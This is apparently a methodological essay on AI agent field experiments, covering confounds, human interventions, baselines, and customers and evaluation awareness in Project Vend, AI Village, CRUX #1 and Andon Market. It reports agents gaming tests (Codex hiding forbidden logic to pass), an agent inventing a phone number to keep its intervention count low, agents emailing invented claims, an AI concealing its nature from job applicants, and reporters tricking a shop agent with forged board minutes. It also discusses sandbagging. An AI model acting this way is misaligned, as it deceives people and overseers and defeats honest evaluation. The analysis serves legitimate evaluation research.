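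A small error rate matters more to a long run than to a single question. If errors occur at random in 0.8% of requests, an agent that makes 500 requests has a 98% chance of at least one error. In practice the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. The fault therefore affected fewer runs than this calculation implies, but more of the requests within each affected run.

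The faults may have affected both field experiments. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were in AI Village on the days of the corruption, but third-party cloud platforms were not affected, so whether the Village was exposed depends on how it accessed the models. According to AI Digest's summary of that week, the agents spent most of it documenting "platform bugs" that were probably their own mistakes. They made similar complaints in October, so the corruption isn't needed to explain the ones from that week, but a researcher studying the week should know about it. Project Vend used Sonnet 4 for part of phase two, and a message from Seymour Cash sets a revenue target for the third quarter, which includes August. Anthropic's account of the shop does not mention the faults.

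Researchers would have struggled to notice the problem in time. Anthropic's own tests missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the early complaints looked like normal variation. *Model output quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes the status notice that gave the dates of the Sonnet 4 fault. Willison published his post on 9 September, five weeks after the fault began.

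A scaffold from an outside supplier can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding scaffold in March and April 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the agent keep losing its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to write less, which a later test showed had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April. The bug would have been especially harmful in a field experiment, where agents spend hours waiting for replies. A team that recorded only the model's name would have seen no change in its records.

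Websites, platform rules and seasons change too. AI Village's agents have run into a ban from Reddit and CAPTCHAs that blocked them from recruiting participants. In CRUX #1, where nearly all the cost came from waiting for Apple, the agent changed how it worked partway through, delegating its checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes. Kapoor and colleagues report that this cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour. Ten days at the original rate would have cost about $8,400, so the $1,000 total depended on the length of Apple's queue at the time and on a lucky change by the agent. They also point out that the internet available to an agent keeps growing. A repeat a year later may succeed because the agent has found an account of the first attempt.

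### Keeping changes apart

The simplest remedy is a dated log of every change to the model, prompts, tools, permissions, staff and scaffold version, with the reason for each. The reasons matter because teams tend to repair things after a bad week, and a very bad week is usually followed by a better one anyway. If the correlation between one week's profit and the next is 0.3, a week that falls $100 below average is followed, on average, by one only $30 below. A repair made in between will therefore appear to have raised profit by $70 even if it did nothing. When two changes are made on the same day, the log can't separate their effects, but it does let readers see that the effects are confounded.

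Requesting one dated version of the model instead of the newest, known as pinning, is also easy and prevents silent upgrades. It would not have prevented the server faults of 2025 or the scaffold changes of 2026. Developers also withdraw old models, which Binksmith cites as one reason agents leave the Village. A team can run the same few test tasks every day to detect faults, but this will catch only large ones. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77% with conventional reliability takes about 2,900 attempts before the fall and the same number after it.

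The team can freeze the setup for several weeks at a time to get a clear comparison of behaviour before and after a change. However, known faults continue during a freeze, and sometimes that is unacceptable. When agents in the Village emailed invented claims to strangers, the organisers had good reason to step in at once. They later required agents to get approval before contacting people. A freeze therefore needs an exception for harm, and the team should treat the days after such an intervention as a new period.

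Freezing the model and tools doesn't stop the outside world from changing, so it helps to have a comparison that runs over the same weeks. There are several ways to get one.

**Overlap** means running the old and new setups side by side. AI Village did this when it added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, and over four months the organisers noticed no major difference between the copies. This is useful evidence that the scaffold had no large effect, though it comes from general impressions of one copy in each setup. The Village also kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet running while newer models joined and left. Tekofsky reports that Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches and Sonnet 8 in the same chess tournament. This is better evidence of progress than the two charity totals because both agents faced the same conditions, but Sonnet had many more months of memories, which may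 have helped or hindered it. Overlap roughly doubles the cost of a single-agent study, and two agents in one shop would compete for the same customers.

**Staggered changes** suit a study with several sites. Anthropic could have given the New York shop a CEO in week 5, San Francisco in week 9 and London in week 13. If discounts fell in each city just after its own change, and not before, a coincidence such as customers getting bored would be a poor explanation. The sites still waiting for the change serve as controls. *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits* uses Scotland as a control to judge a health reform that applied only in England. Three shops are still very few. If the team draws the order at random, there are only six possible orders, so even a perfect match between changes and results would occur by chance one time in six. With four shops,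 it would be one in 24. Each shop would also need its own agent with its own memory, which makes the design more expensive than opening branches under one manager.

**Withdrawal**, which needs only one site, means removing a component and checking whether the effect goes away. Anthropic suspected that its CEO agent was a hindrance, so a month without it would have been an obvious test. But an agent that had learned stricter habits from the CEO might keep them, so withdrawal would underestimate the effect.

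**Random alternation** chooses the setup for each week at random, so seasonal changes and hidden faults are as likely to fall on one setup as on the other. But weekly switching requires a long study. With the same $100 standard deviation, detecting a $50 difference in weekly profit at the usual 80% power would take about 126 weeks. Stock, prices and memories would also carry over from one setup to the next.

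Smaller decisions are much easier to alternate. Seymour Cash ruled on more than 900 requests for leniency. If Anthropic had sent a random half of them to the CEO and let Claudius decide the rest, it could have measured the difference in approval rates to within about seven percentage points. That margin assumes independent requests, and repeated requests from the same customers would widen it. The test would not measure the effect on profit, but it would answer the question that Anthropic introduced the CEO to address, at almost no extra cost.

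After a study ends, a team can still test its conclusion with false dates. *The health impact of Scotland's Baby Box Scheme* repeated its analysis as if the scheme had started up to 48 weeks earlier or later than it did. If a shop's profits appear to shift just as much at a date when nothing happened, the shift at the real date is not good evidence that the change made then affected profits. This test takes only a few hours of analysis, but it cannot separate the effects of changes that happened on the same date.

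### Whether a frozen study goes out of date

AI models change so quickly that a study with a fixed setup can be outdated before it ends. AI Village hosted 19 models in nine months, and Project Vend used three in its first year. If Project Vend had kept Sonnet 3.7 and its original tools for the whole year, it would have produced very clean data about a setup that nobody would still choose for running a shop.

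This is a strong argument against freezing everything for a year, but it does not justify changing everything at will. Four to eight weeks is often enough to compare two versions of a tool or procedure, and researchers can leave a model released in the meantime until the next period. Results also go out of date when the setup changes continually. The phase-two profits came from a series of setups that Anthropic has already replaced, and nobody can tell which parts of them to copy.

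How constant a study's setup must stay depends on what the study claims. A team that only wants to show that an agent can make a profit can change anything, as long as it reports which version succeeded and with what help. But if the team credits the result to the model, the CEO or the customer software, it has to keep everything else constant or vary it by design.

Project Vend also provides evidence about the agent and the people maintaining it as a combined system. Anthropic and Andon Labs, who could replace the model and repair the tools whenever something went wrong, turned a loss-making shop into one that usually made money. For a company considering a similar project, this may be more useful than a result about the agent alone, since the company would maintain its own system too. But it would have to include its engineers' time in the cost.

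## How much of the result is due to the agent?

A shop agent's results depend on the engineers who maintain it and on other people who prepare the run and step in when it stalls. The results may also depend on software that someone else wrote or an audience that someone else attracted. To decide how much credit the agent deserves, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without one of these contributions.

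### Human help in CRUX #1

The App Store experiment documents human help unusually well. Kapoor and colleagues chose a simple app to test the agent on paperwork more than on programming. The agent had to obtain the certificates that identify an app's developer to Apple, prepare screenshots, publish a privacy policy, fill in questionnaires and answer any objections from Apple's reviewers.

The agent received a good deal of help before the experiment started. The team gave it full control of a virtual Mac and set up its email, developer and code-hosting accounts, which took about eight hours of staff time and $50 in model usage. They then did two dry runs and fixed the scaffold faults they found. The count of interventions includes none of this work. At $100 an hour, the eight hours would cost $800, or 32 times the $25 the agent spent on building and submitting the app. A spammer would pay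 for the setup only once, so over a thousand apps it would add less than a dollar to the cost of each.

The main run cost $991, of which about $966 went on checking whether Apple had made a decision. Much of this came from the team's choice to wake the agent every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's default of every 30. If the cost is proportional to the number of checks, the default would have cut the $966 to about $160.

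The team judged the run mainly by whether the app was published. They also counted interventions and separated the avoidable ones, which reflect a limitation of the agent, from those that Apple's rules or faulty infrastructure made necessary. The paper lists only three causes for the four necessary interventions, but the fourth appears to be a login, mentioned in a footnote in the essay version by Kapoor and colleagues. The team doesn't say in either version what would have happened without each intervention, though the descriptions usually make it fairly clear.

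| Obstacle | What the team did | Likely result without help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent needed someone to log in to the Apple developer account | Logged in | The run stops |
| Apple blocks simulated clicks on two-factor authentication prompts | Approved the prompt | The run stops |
| OpenClaw crashed | Restarted it | The run stops |
| The agent could not find credentials it already had | Suggested reusing them | The agent stops checking for Apple's decision |
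| Apple's rules require human approval before release | Approved the release | The app stays unpublished |

Kapoor and colleagues counted only the missing credentials as avoidable. They call their treatment of the crash a judgement call, and it depends on what "the agent" means. If the claim is about Claude Opus 4.6, it makes sense to excuse the crash, because the fault was in the scaffold. But a claim about the whole system should include the crash, because anyone who installs OpenClaw gets its crashes as well as its abilities.

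The credentials failure raises the same question. The paper attributes it to poor memory management, but an agent's memory depends partly on how the scaffold stores and retrieves its notes. An evaluator who excuses every scaffold fault might therefore excuse both failures, while one who holds the whole system responsible would count both.

The rule can also influence the agent. The team told the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent the phone number.

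### A record for each intervention

A bare count of interventions treats a restart and a decisive piece of advice as equal. It would be more useful to record five things each time someone steps in:

- **Time:** when the help began and ended, and what stage the run had reached.
- **Trigger:** whether the agent asked for help, an alarm went off, or someone noticed a problem during a routine check.
- **Person:** who acted, and how much they knew about the task.
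- **Content:** the exact words or actions, including any information the agent did not already have.
- **Counterfactual:** whether the run would have stopped, slowed down or taken a different course without the help.

Someone should fill in the last item at the time, before the final result is known, because it is easy to remember help as unimportant once a run has succeeded. The record should also cover repairs made between dry runs.

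CRUX #1 shows why the timing of an intervention matters. According to the paper, the agent had asked for credentials before it reached Apple's request for a phone number, but the help with credentials let it resume monitoring, which began only after submission. These may have been two separate requests. If the avoidable intervention came after submission, the agent had built and submitted the app without avoidable help, and Apple would have reviewed it anyway. If it came before, the agent might never have submitted the app without it. Readers can check the logs the team released, but a timestamp in the paper would have been easier.

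### When one hint decides the result

In *Can You Train a Computer?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos describes an experiment in which the content of the help mattered much more than the amount. He asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to make a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, work as a simple computer that runs programs in SUBLEQ. This language has a single instruction, which subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to another line if the result is zero or less. The agents could train the network or set its internal numbers by hand, but they could not write the instruction's logic into the surrounding code.

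Both agents first tried to train a network and failed. Codex then put parts of the forbidden logic into ordinary code and passed the tests. Claude Code also took a shortcut, but when Papailiopoulos asked whether its design was a real transformer, it answered that it was not and built a real one with hand-set numbers. That version passed all the tests and followed the rules, although it was not a trained computer. In their survey, Kapoor and colleagues describe this round as fully autonomous and report that both agents failed by cheating. They omit Papailiopoulos's question and the legitimate solution that followed it.

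In the next round, Papailiopoulos guided the agents towards a trained network. They received similar numbers of messages, about 26 for Codex and 22 for Claude Code, but different kinds of help. In most of his messages to Codex, he told it to try harder or use a bigger model, while he gave Claude Code advice on the design. Claude Code's network had been choosing among about 65,000 possible values, and he suggested breaking the numbers into bytes, which have only 256 possible values each. He calls this arguably the most important reason that the training worked. The finished network was correct in more than 99.5% of about 800 tests on programs it had not seen in training. Codex never produced a trained network that met the standard.

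Papailiopoulos says that he would reject a comparison of the two agents as confounded. Codex was also attempting a harder problem, with values up to about 8 million instead of 128. He still concludes that direction mattered more than encouragement, but that conclusion has the same weakness, because the two kinds of help went to different agents and the one given direction had the easier problem. A better test would try each kind of help with each agent, in fresh sessions and on the same problem. The experiment does show that Claude Code could do all the engineering once someone had supplied a key idea. It gives little reason to think that Claude Code would have found the idea itself.

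### Help from existing software

Human work can also contribute to a run through existing software. *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how Faulkner and Claude produced vinext for about $1,100 in model usage. Claude wrote almost every line of code, but Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with it, set the tasks, and regularly corrected its course over more than 800 sessions. The $1,100 doesn't include his time.

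Next.js already had thousands of tests, and the project copied many of them. When Claude's code failed a test, Claude received the error message and tried again. The tests therefore specified much of the product and found many of the mistakes. Vite, an existing build tool, handled other difficult parts, and a Vite plugin supplied a feature whose absence Faulkner says would have been a "dealbreaker". The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes the project as replacing Next.js's build dependency with Vite, which sounds like a much smaller task than rebuilding a framework from scratch.

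Faulkner acknowledges these advantages. He writes that the project needed good documentation, a thorough test suite, a solid build tool and a capable model, and would have gone much less well if any one of them had been missing. This is plausible, but he did not test it by removing any of them. An earlier attempt at Cloudflare had failed, and he also attributes the later success to better AI. The post doesn't describe the tools or staff of the earlier attempt, so readers can't tell what else had changed.

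In his speed measurements, Next.js took 7.38 seconds to build a test application. Vinext took 4.64 seconds with version 7 of Vite and 1.67 seconds with version 8, which has a new bundler, the component that combines code into files for the browser. The headline claim that vinext builds applications up to four times faster is true, but more than half of the time saved (2.97 of 5.71 seconds) came from the newer version of Vite, which the vinext project did not write.

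### What to compare the agent with

A *baseline* is the result of a comparison case pursuing the same goal. The best baseline depends on the claim, and an open-ended goal may need several.

Comparing the agent with a person given the same budget shows whether its performance is good by ordinary standards. In Claude Plays Pokemon, the agent made real progress but was stuck in one area for about 80 hours. Kapoor and colleagues point out that most children finish the whole game in about 25 hours.

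The budget has to cover time and tools as well as money. In CRUX #1, $991 would buy about ten hours of a developer's time at $100 an hour, while $25 would buy 15 minutes. Which figure is used matters because a person can wait for Apple's decision at no cost.

Comparing an agent with a simple script shows whether the task needs a language model. In CRUX #1, a short program could have checked the app's status on Apple's servers every five minutes for almost nothing. An agent would have been more useful if Apple had raised objections, but Apple raised no substantial ones. Most of the money therefore went on a stage that a script would have handled just as well.

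Trivial solutions can also score well. In the SUBLEQ experiment, only two of the 33 items in the computer's state change at each step, so a network that simply copies its input gets about 94% of them right, a score that would impress anyone who did not know this. Similarly, Tekofsky reports that the only checkmates in the AI Village's chess tournament came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program that can win without an agent's help.

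Comparing a newer model with an older one helps to show progress, provided the older one has the same tools and enough time. For example, in the AI Village's project to build a digital museum, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 8 exhibits and Claude Opus 4.5 made 18, though their memories also differed.

*Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes a fuller set of comparisons, which Anthropic ran on tasks with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone, but people with access to Claude were about twice as effective as people without it. On its own, the model-only result would have suggested that Claude contributed nothing. According to Clark, a later model completed tasks alone about 20 times faster than the previous human record.

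**No agent at all** is an easy baseline to forget because it scores zero on a benchmark. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) includes it on charts of accuracy against cost, as a point with zero accuracy and zero cost, since anyone can choose not to use an agent. In field experiments, some results would occur without an agent. An office fridge with a price list and a payment code would sell drinks, and a charity page would receive some donations.

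The $2,000 that the AI Village raised for charity is difficult to interpret because the agents had an audience and helpers in the chat. If a plain donation link shown to the same viewers would have raised $1,500, the agents' appeals added $500. If the link would have raised only $100, they added $1,900. Nobody measured what the link alone would have raised, and the later fundraiser doesn't show this either, because it also had an audience.

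Researchers also may not need to exclude the audience's donations completely. Many people came because AI agents were raising money, so their donations may count as evidence that agents can attract money as a spectacle, but they shouldn't count as evidence that the agents are skilled fundraisers, because another fundraiser could have done as well with the same publicity.

The organisers could have tested the narrower claim by showing a random half of visitors the agents' appeal and the other half a plain link. They would have needed about 2,300 visitors in each group to distinguish a donation rate of 2% from one of 1% with 80% power. If the Village had too few visitors for that, they could at least have asked donors how they had heard of the campaign, to separate existing followers from people the agents had recruited.

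### Dividing the credit between model and tools

An *ablation* is a repeat of an experiment with one component removed or changed. Suppose a shop installs a new model and new tools, and someone has measured its average weekly profit in all four combinations:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | −$50 | $40 |
| **New model** | $10 | $60 |

A before-and-after comparison shows only that profit rose by $110, from −$50 to $60. If the shop installs the model first, profit rises by $60, and the tools then add $50. If it installs the tools first, they add $90, and the model then adds $20. The model's share of the improvement is therefore $60 or $20, depending on the order.

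Both figures are correct. They differ because the two changes partly solve the same problems. For example, a better model might remember what each item cost, but that helps less if an inventory tool already displays the cost. The new model alone adds $60 and the new tools alone add $90, which sum to $150, but together they add only $110. The difference of −$40 is called the *interaction*. In another shop it could be positive, for instance if only the new model could operate the new tools.

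One way to assign a single share is to average over the two orders, which gives the model $40 and the tools $70. An advantage of this method, called the Shapley value, is that the shares add up to $110. But no shop gains $40 by changing its model, so the average is a convention for dividing credit and a poor guide to what to buy. A shop that already has the new tools should expect to gain $20 a week from the new model, and one with the old tools should expect to gain $60.

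A *full factorial design* tests every combination of components. With two versions of each component, the number of setups doubles with each component added, so two components need four setups and five need 32. Phase two of Project Vend changed at least five kinds of thing, so a full test with one month per setup would take a single shop at least 32 months. A quicker option is to start with the complete system and remove one component at a time, which needs only six setups for five components. This shows what each component adds to the others, but the contributions may not add up to the total. In the invented shop, the contributions would be $20 for the model and $50 for the tools, which leaves $40 of the total unassigned.

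Differences between runs further increase the number of runs needed. If the standard deviation of average profit across runs of the same setup is $20, one run of each combination estimates the interaction with a standard error of $40, as large as the interaction. Detecting it with 80% power would take about eight runs per combination, or 32 in all. Few field experiments can include that many, so it is sensible to test the component given the most credit in the report and leave the rest as one package.

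### How much scaffolds change results

Benchmarks make it affordable to compare models and scaffolds. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. On two benchmarks, the researchers ran the same models in a task-specific scaffold and a general-purpose one. The task-specific scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench.

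If the scaffolds were equally good, a result at least as favourable as 11 out of 12 would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time, and one at least as favourable as 9 out of 12 about 7% of the time. Some comparisons use the same model with different amounts of reasoning, so they are not fully independent. Given this, the SWE-bench result is good evidence, but the other is only suggestive. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

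The best scaffold also depended on the model. On a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A field experiment that runs both companies' models in one scaffold may therefore favour one company's models. On the same benchmark, Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171, while their accuracy differed by two percentage points. The paper attributes this ninefold cost gap to the scaffold, but the model also changed, so the scaffold may account for only part of it.

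Scaffolds can contaminate a result too. One that came with τ-bench, the airline benchmark, contained real test problems among its worked examples. The leaderboard team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded the scaffold. Agents also met an obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. The agents might have failed some of those tasks anyway, but blaming the model for all of them would probably understate its ability.

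If the scaffold can alter results on short tasks with fixed rules, researchers can't safely attribute the result of a field experiment with only one scaffold to the model. The size of that effect in a shop or a fundraiser is unknown, and newer models may depend less on specialised scaffolds than the 2025 models in these tests.

### One agent or the whole Village

When several agents work together, each one's result depends partly on the others. The AI Village's organisers have made two comparisons that help separate the agents' contributions.

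Tekofsky reports that in a few experiments where a single agent pursued one of the Village's goals, the agent was typically about as effective as the whole group. If this is right, one agent could have achieved most of the Village's results, and the others added more cost than achievement. But Tekofsky does not say which goals and agents were used, or how effectiveness was compared. With only a few repeats, the experiments could easily have missed a large benefit from teamwork on some goals.

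The organisers also repeated a contest to complete as many games as possible, this time without the shared chat. In the original contest, agents announced which games they were winning, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. Without the chat, each agent stayed with the first game it found. Some of the original scores therefore depended on information from rivals, which makes the contest a poor measure of individual ability.

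These findings are compatible. Sharing information helped agents choose better games but also spread false claims, such as the contact list that o3 invented. Over many goals, the benefits and losses may have roughly cancelled out. A useful follow-up would repeat several goals with one agent, several agents without a chat, and several agents with a chat. Comparing the first two conditions would show the value of extra agents, and comparing the last two would show the value of communication.

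### Whether the parts matter to users

A shop owner might reasonably object that customers deal with the whole system and do not care whether the model or the inventory software produced the result. If the owner is deciding whether to keep exactly that system, total profit is the right measure, and a factorial experiment to separate their effects would cost more than it was worth. The owner would still need a baseline, since a cheap vending machine might earn the same profit.

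Few readers of a field experiment will use exactly the same system. Someone who replaces the model, drops a tool or works without the original staff needs to know which parts of the system the result depended on. In Papailiopoulos's experiment, the help came from an expert who had worked on the problem for years.

The kind of help an agent received affects predictions about how quickly an ability will spread. The help in CRUX #1 was mostly cheap and required little skill. If each app needed ten minutes of a person's attention for logins and approvals, a thousand apps would take about 167 hours, which a spam business could easily pay for, so the five interventions should not reassure Apple much. Claude Code's success with SUBLEQ relied on expert advice, which is much scarcer, so it is weaker evidence that people without that expertise could soon get similar results.

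Existing software can be equally scarce. A company rebuilding a poorly documented internal system can use the same model as Faulkner at the same price, but would have to write the tests itself.

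## Do the people and agents involved behave as they normally would?

An agent's results depend partly on its *counterparties*, the people, firms and other agents it deals with during a run. In the best-known field experiments, the customers were an unusual group. If counterparties attack an agent more than strangers would, the results understate how well it would do in ordinary business, and if they are kinder than strangers, the results overstate it. The agent may not behave normally either, because it can work out that someone is testing it.

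### Tricksters and fans

Anthropic concedes that its employees "are not entirely typical customers". Besides trying to get discounts, they ordered sensitive items from Claudius and asked for instructions for making harmful substances, which it refused to give. Anthropic reports that in the second phase, some tried to buy gold bars for less than their market value, and one convinced Claudius that staff had elected a colleague named Mihir as chief executive of the business. A normal office shop would have few such customers, so this bias makes the agent look worse.

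The staff also gave Claudius advice that a stranger might not have given. When it was about to agree to a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Another told it that the $10 an hour it was offering for a security officer was below California's minimum wage. These warnings may have prevented legal trouble, but they did little for weekly profit, while discounts and free gifts constantly cost the shop money. On balance, the staff probably made the shop look less profitable than ordinary customers would have.

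Claudius met even more determined customers at the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic invited the paper's reporters when its own staff began to lose interest in tricking the agent. Joanna Stern, who hosted the machine in the newsroom for three weeks in late 2025, describes the test in an article carried by To Vima. The first version, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues were in the chat. Then Stern let in nearly 70 journalists. One exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

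After a week, Anthropic brought in a second version with Sonnet 4.5 and the CEO agent, Seymour Cash. It held out for a while. Then the reporter with the Soviet story came back with forged company papers and board minutes suspending Seymour's powers. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

The size of the crowd may explain part of the collapse. Suppose each person has a 3% chance of finding a trick that works in a given week. The chance that at least one person succeeds that week is 14% with five people and 88% with 70. Since one successful trick made everything free for everybody, the result depended much more on the best attacker than on the average reporter.

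Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, told Stern that earlier models would have done far worse. The newsroom test can't confirm this, because the second version faced reporters who already had a week's practice. Testing each version in a separate newsroom with no experience would have given a fairer comparison. Graham also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude, which is another reason not to generalise from it.

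The experiment is still useful as a security test, because a shop that lets the public negotiate in an open chat will sooner or later meet somebody very persistent. Agents outside the newsroom showed the same weakness. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, including one that added "trust" and "business" scores to every message at a customer's request. But forging board minutes to get free snacks is fraud in ordinary trade, and the reporters had been invited to try it. Their success rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often a shop would suffer such attacks.

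Many of the AI Village's customers and readers already followed the project, which biased them towards goodwill. Tekofsky reports that the most popular of the agents' blogs gained 98 subscribers in a week. That is respectable for a new blog, but some of those readers were probably interested because an AI wrote it. People outside the audience were less welcoming. When the agents spent the holidays performing "acts of kindness", viewers sent them requests for help, while some strangers considered the agents' thank-you emails spam. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the charity Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection when the agents pitched it a website on poverty benefits.

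### Novelty and being watched

People may behave differently because something is new (a *novelty effect*) or because they know that someone is watching (an *observer effect*). Project Vend probably had both. Employees dealt with Claudius in a company chat channel, where a successful trick also entertained their colleagues. After many months, they tried to trick it less often and profits improved. Anthropic lists customers' fatigue among the things that helped. At the newspaper, the host was writing an article about the machine, which would have been less interesting if the machine had behaved sensibly.

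If customers tire of pressing for deals, a shop could go from a loss to a profit even though its agent is as easy to persuade as before. Suppose the shop sells 100 items a week and makes $2 on each at full price. Customers press for a deal on 40 of them, the agent gives in half the time, and each concession costs $12. The shop earns $200 before concessions and loses $240 on them, so it ends the week with a $40 loss. A few months later, it still sells 100 items a week, but customers press for a deal on only 10. The agent still gives in half the time, so concessions cost $60 and the shop makes $140.

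The share of requests that the agent grants would reveal this, because it stays at 50% throughout. A team has to record refused requests as well as discounts to calculate it. Even this share can mislead if the people who keep trying are the most skilful. The share also has to cover every kind of trick, since Anthropic says its staff stopped pressing for deals largely because they had moved on to other tricks.

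Novelty can temporarily raise sales. Someone may buy a metal cube from an AI once, for the story, and never need another. If sales fall after the first few months, the agent hasn't necessarily become worse at selling.

### A shop open to the public

Andon Labs has since opened a shop for ordinary customers, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. A Claude-based agent called Luna has run it since April 2026, ordering stock, setting prices and planning shifts. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna a budget of $100,000. The company legally employs the human attendants.

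Almost anyone who buys something at Andon Market learns that an AI runs it. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes an ordinary boutique interior with attendants who greet customers, so a passer-by could walk in unaware. But the shop's website calls it the city's "first AI-owned boutique" and advertises its appearance on the front page of the *New York Times*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who had to order a soda by telephone from Luna, the AI, although a human clerk was at the counter. Job applicants had less warning, because Luna didn't always tell them that it was an AI. It told one of them only after the applicant remarked that its camera was off.

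The shop's latest results are poor. In mid-September 2026, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that just over $60,000 of the budget remained and that revenue and AI costs were each about $20,000. That revenue averages roughly $130 a day, while Luna had estimated in the spring that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even.

The real loss is probably larger than the $40,000 fall in the budget. Five months' rent comes to $37,500. If one attendant covers the shop's advertised 56 hours a week at an assumed $20 an hour, wages add about $24,000. The AI bill brings the total to more than $80,000, excluding stock, which leaves a loss of over $60,000 after revenue. Andon Labs presumably pays some of these costs from outside the budget.

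Published accounts of the shop describe people who don't buy much, and no crowd trying to cheat it, so an agent can evidently lose money without anyone tricking it. The SFGate reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. A clerk who spoke to *IEEE Spectrum* an hour into his shift had seen two customers, who both took free pins and stickers but bought nothing. Luna's prices can't help sales, since it charges $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

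We can't infer from Andon Market how Claudius would have done with ordinary customers, because the shop also differs in its stock, rent and method of payment. Its customers aren't quite ordinary either. Front-page publicity probably brings in more visitors than a new boutique would normally get, but a smaller share of them are likely to buy something, because some probably come only to look at the AI.

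Luna's employees are counterparties too, and they adapt to their manager. etailment reports 27 cases of someone arriving late and getting no warning. Some of these might not have happened under a stricter manager, since people who find that lateness has no consequences may try less hard to be on time. Employees can also protect the shop from its agent. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that he sometimes ignores Luna's request to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended.

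### When the agent suspects a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Kapoor and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that found it in successive generations of models. Models with this belief may change their behaviour. Tekofsky describes a shift in the AI Village. Early in 2025, agents occasionally thought they were human and planned to attend their own events in person. By the end of the year, they more often assumed that they were in training or under evaluation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning: "It's Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation".

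Gemini was right to suspect an experiment but wrong to call it a simulation, because the Village's agents use the real internet and write to real people. This kind of mistake could do more harm than a correct guess, because an agent that believes its correspondents are imaginary has less reason to worry about annoying or misleading them. The quoted line doesn't show that Gemini reasoned this way, and Gemini may have used the word "simulation" without drawing any conclusion from it.

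Tekofsky gives an example and a direction of change, but no rate. AI Digest could estimate one by searching the 109,000 reasoning summaries it has already reviewed for deception. The result would be a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

Hiding an experiment from the agent is difficult. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius discovered that it was talking to customers through Slack and not by email, as its instructions claimed. Claudius also once insisted that it was a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic mentions the false claim about email when discussing this episode, but doesn't know what triggered the confusion. If the false claim contributed, the attempt at realism produced behaviour that a more honest setup would have avoided.

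Andon Market operates openly. In its *On Running a Real Business*, the agent replies to sceptical comments about the shop on the technology forum Hacker News. The agent evidently knows it has an audience, which may partly explain its patience with late employees.

### Whether it matters less for capability

The CRUX team told their agent that it was being evaluated. Kapoor and colleagues justify this by arguing that capable models are increasingly likely to see through concealment, especially as the team publishes its evaluations and future agents may read about them. They also argue that awareness is mainly a threat to tests of alignment, which examine how a model chooses to behave, because it may behave better when observed. In a test of capability, they write, success demonstrates the ability whether or not the agent knew about the test.

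The argument is convincing for CRUX #1's main result. Knowing about a test doesn't help anyone get a signing certificate from Apple, and the app is in the App Store.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes when a model may have recognised the test. The model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or put in less effort because it treats the task as artificial. Both possibilities are further reasons not to take a failure as proof of inability.

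The secondary measure in CRUX #1, the number of avoidable interventions, is also vulnerable. The team had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which may be why it invented the phone number, although the team had also said it could freely delegate obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. The team could have supplied a real number, so the app's publication didn't depend on the invented one. But asking for a real number would have counted as another intervention, so the count may be low partly because the agent avoided requests that would raise it.

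Either the announcement of a test or the scoring rule could have had this effect. A team could find out which by randomly varying what it tells the agent. Building the app and completing Apple's forms cost only $25 in model usage, and each run could stop before submission, as the rehearsals did. If the agent invented a number in 10% of runs under one set of instructions and 30% under the other, detecting the difference would take about 62 runs under each, or roughly $3,100 in all, plus staff time.

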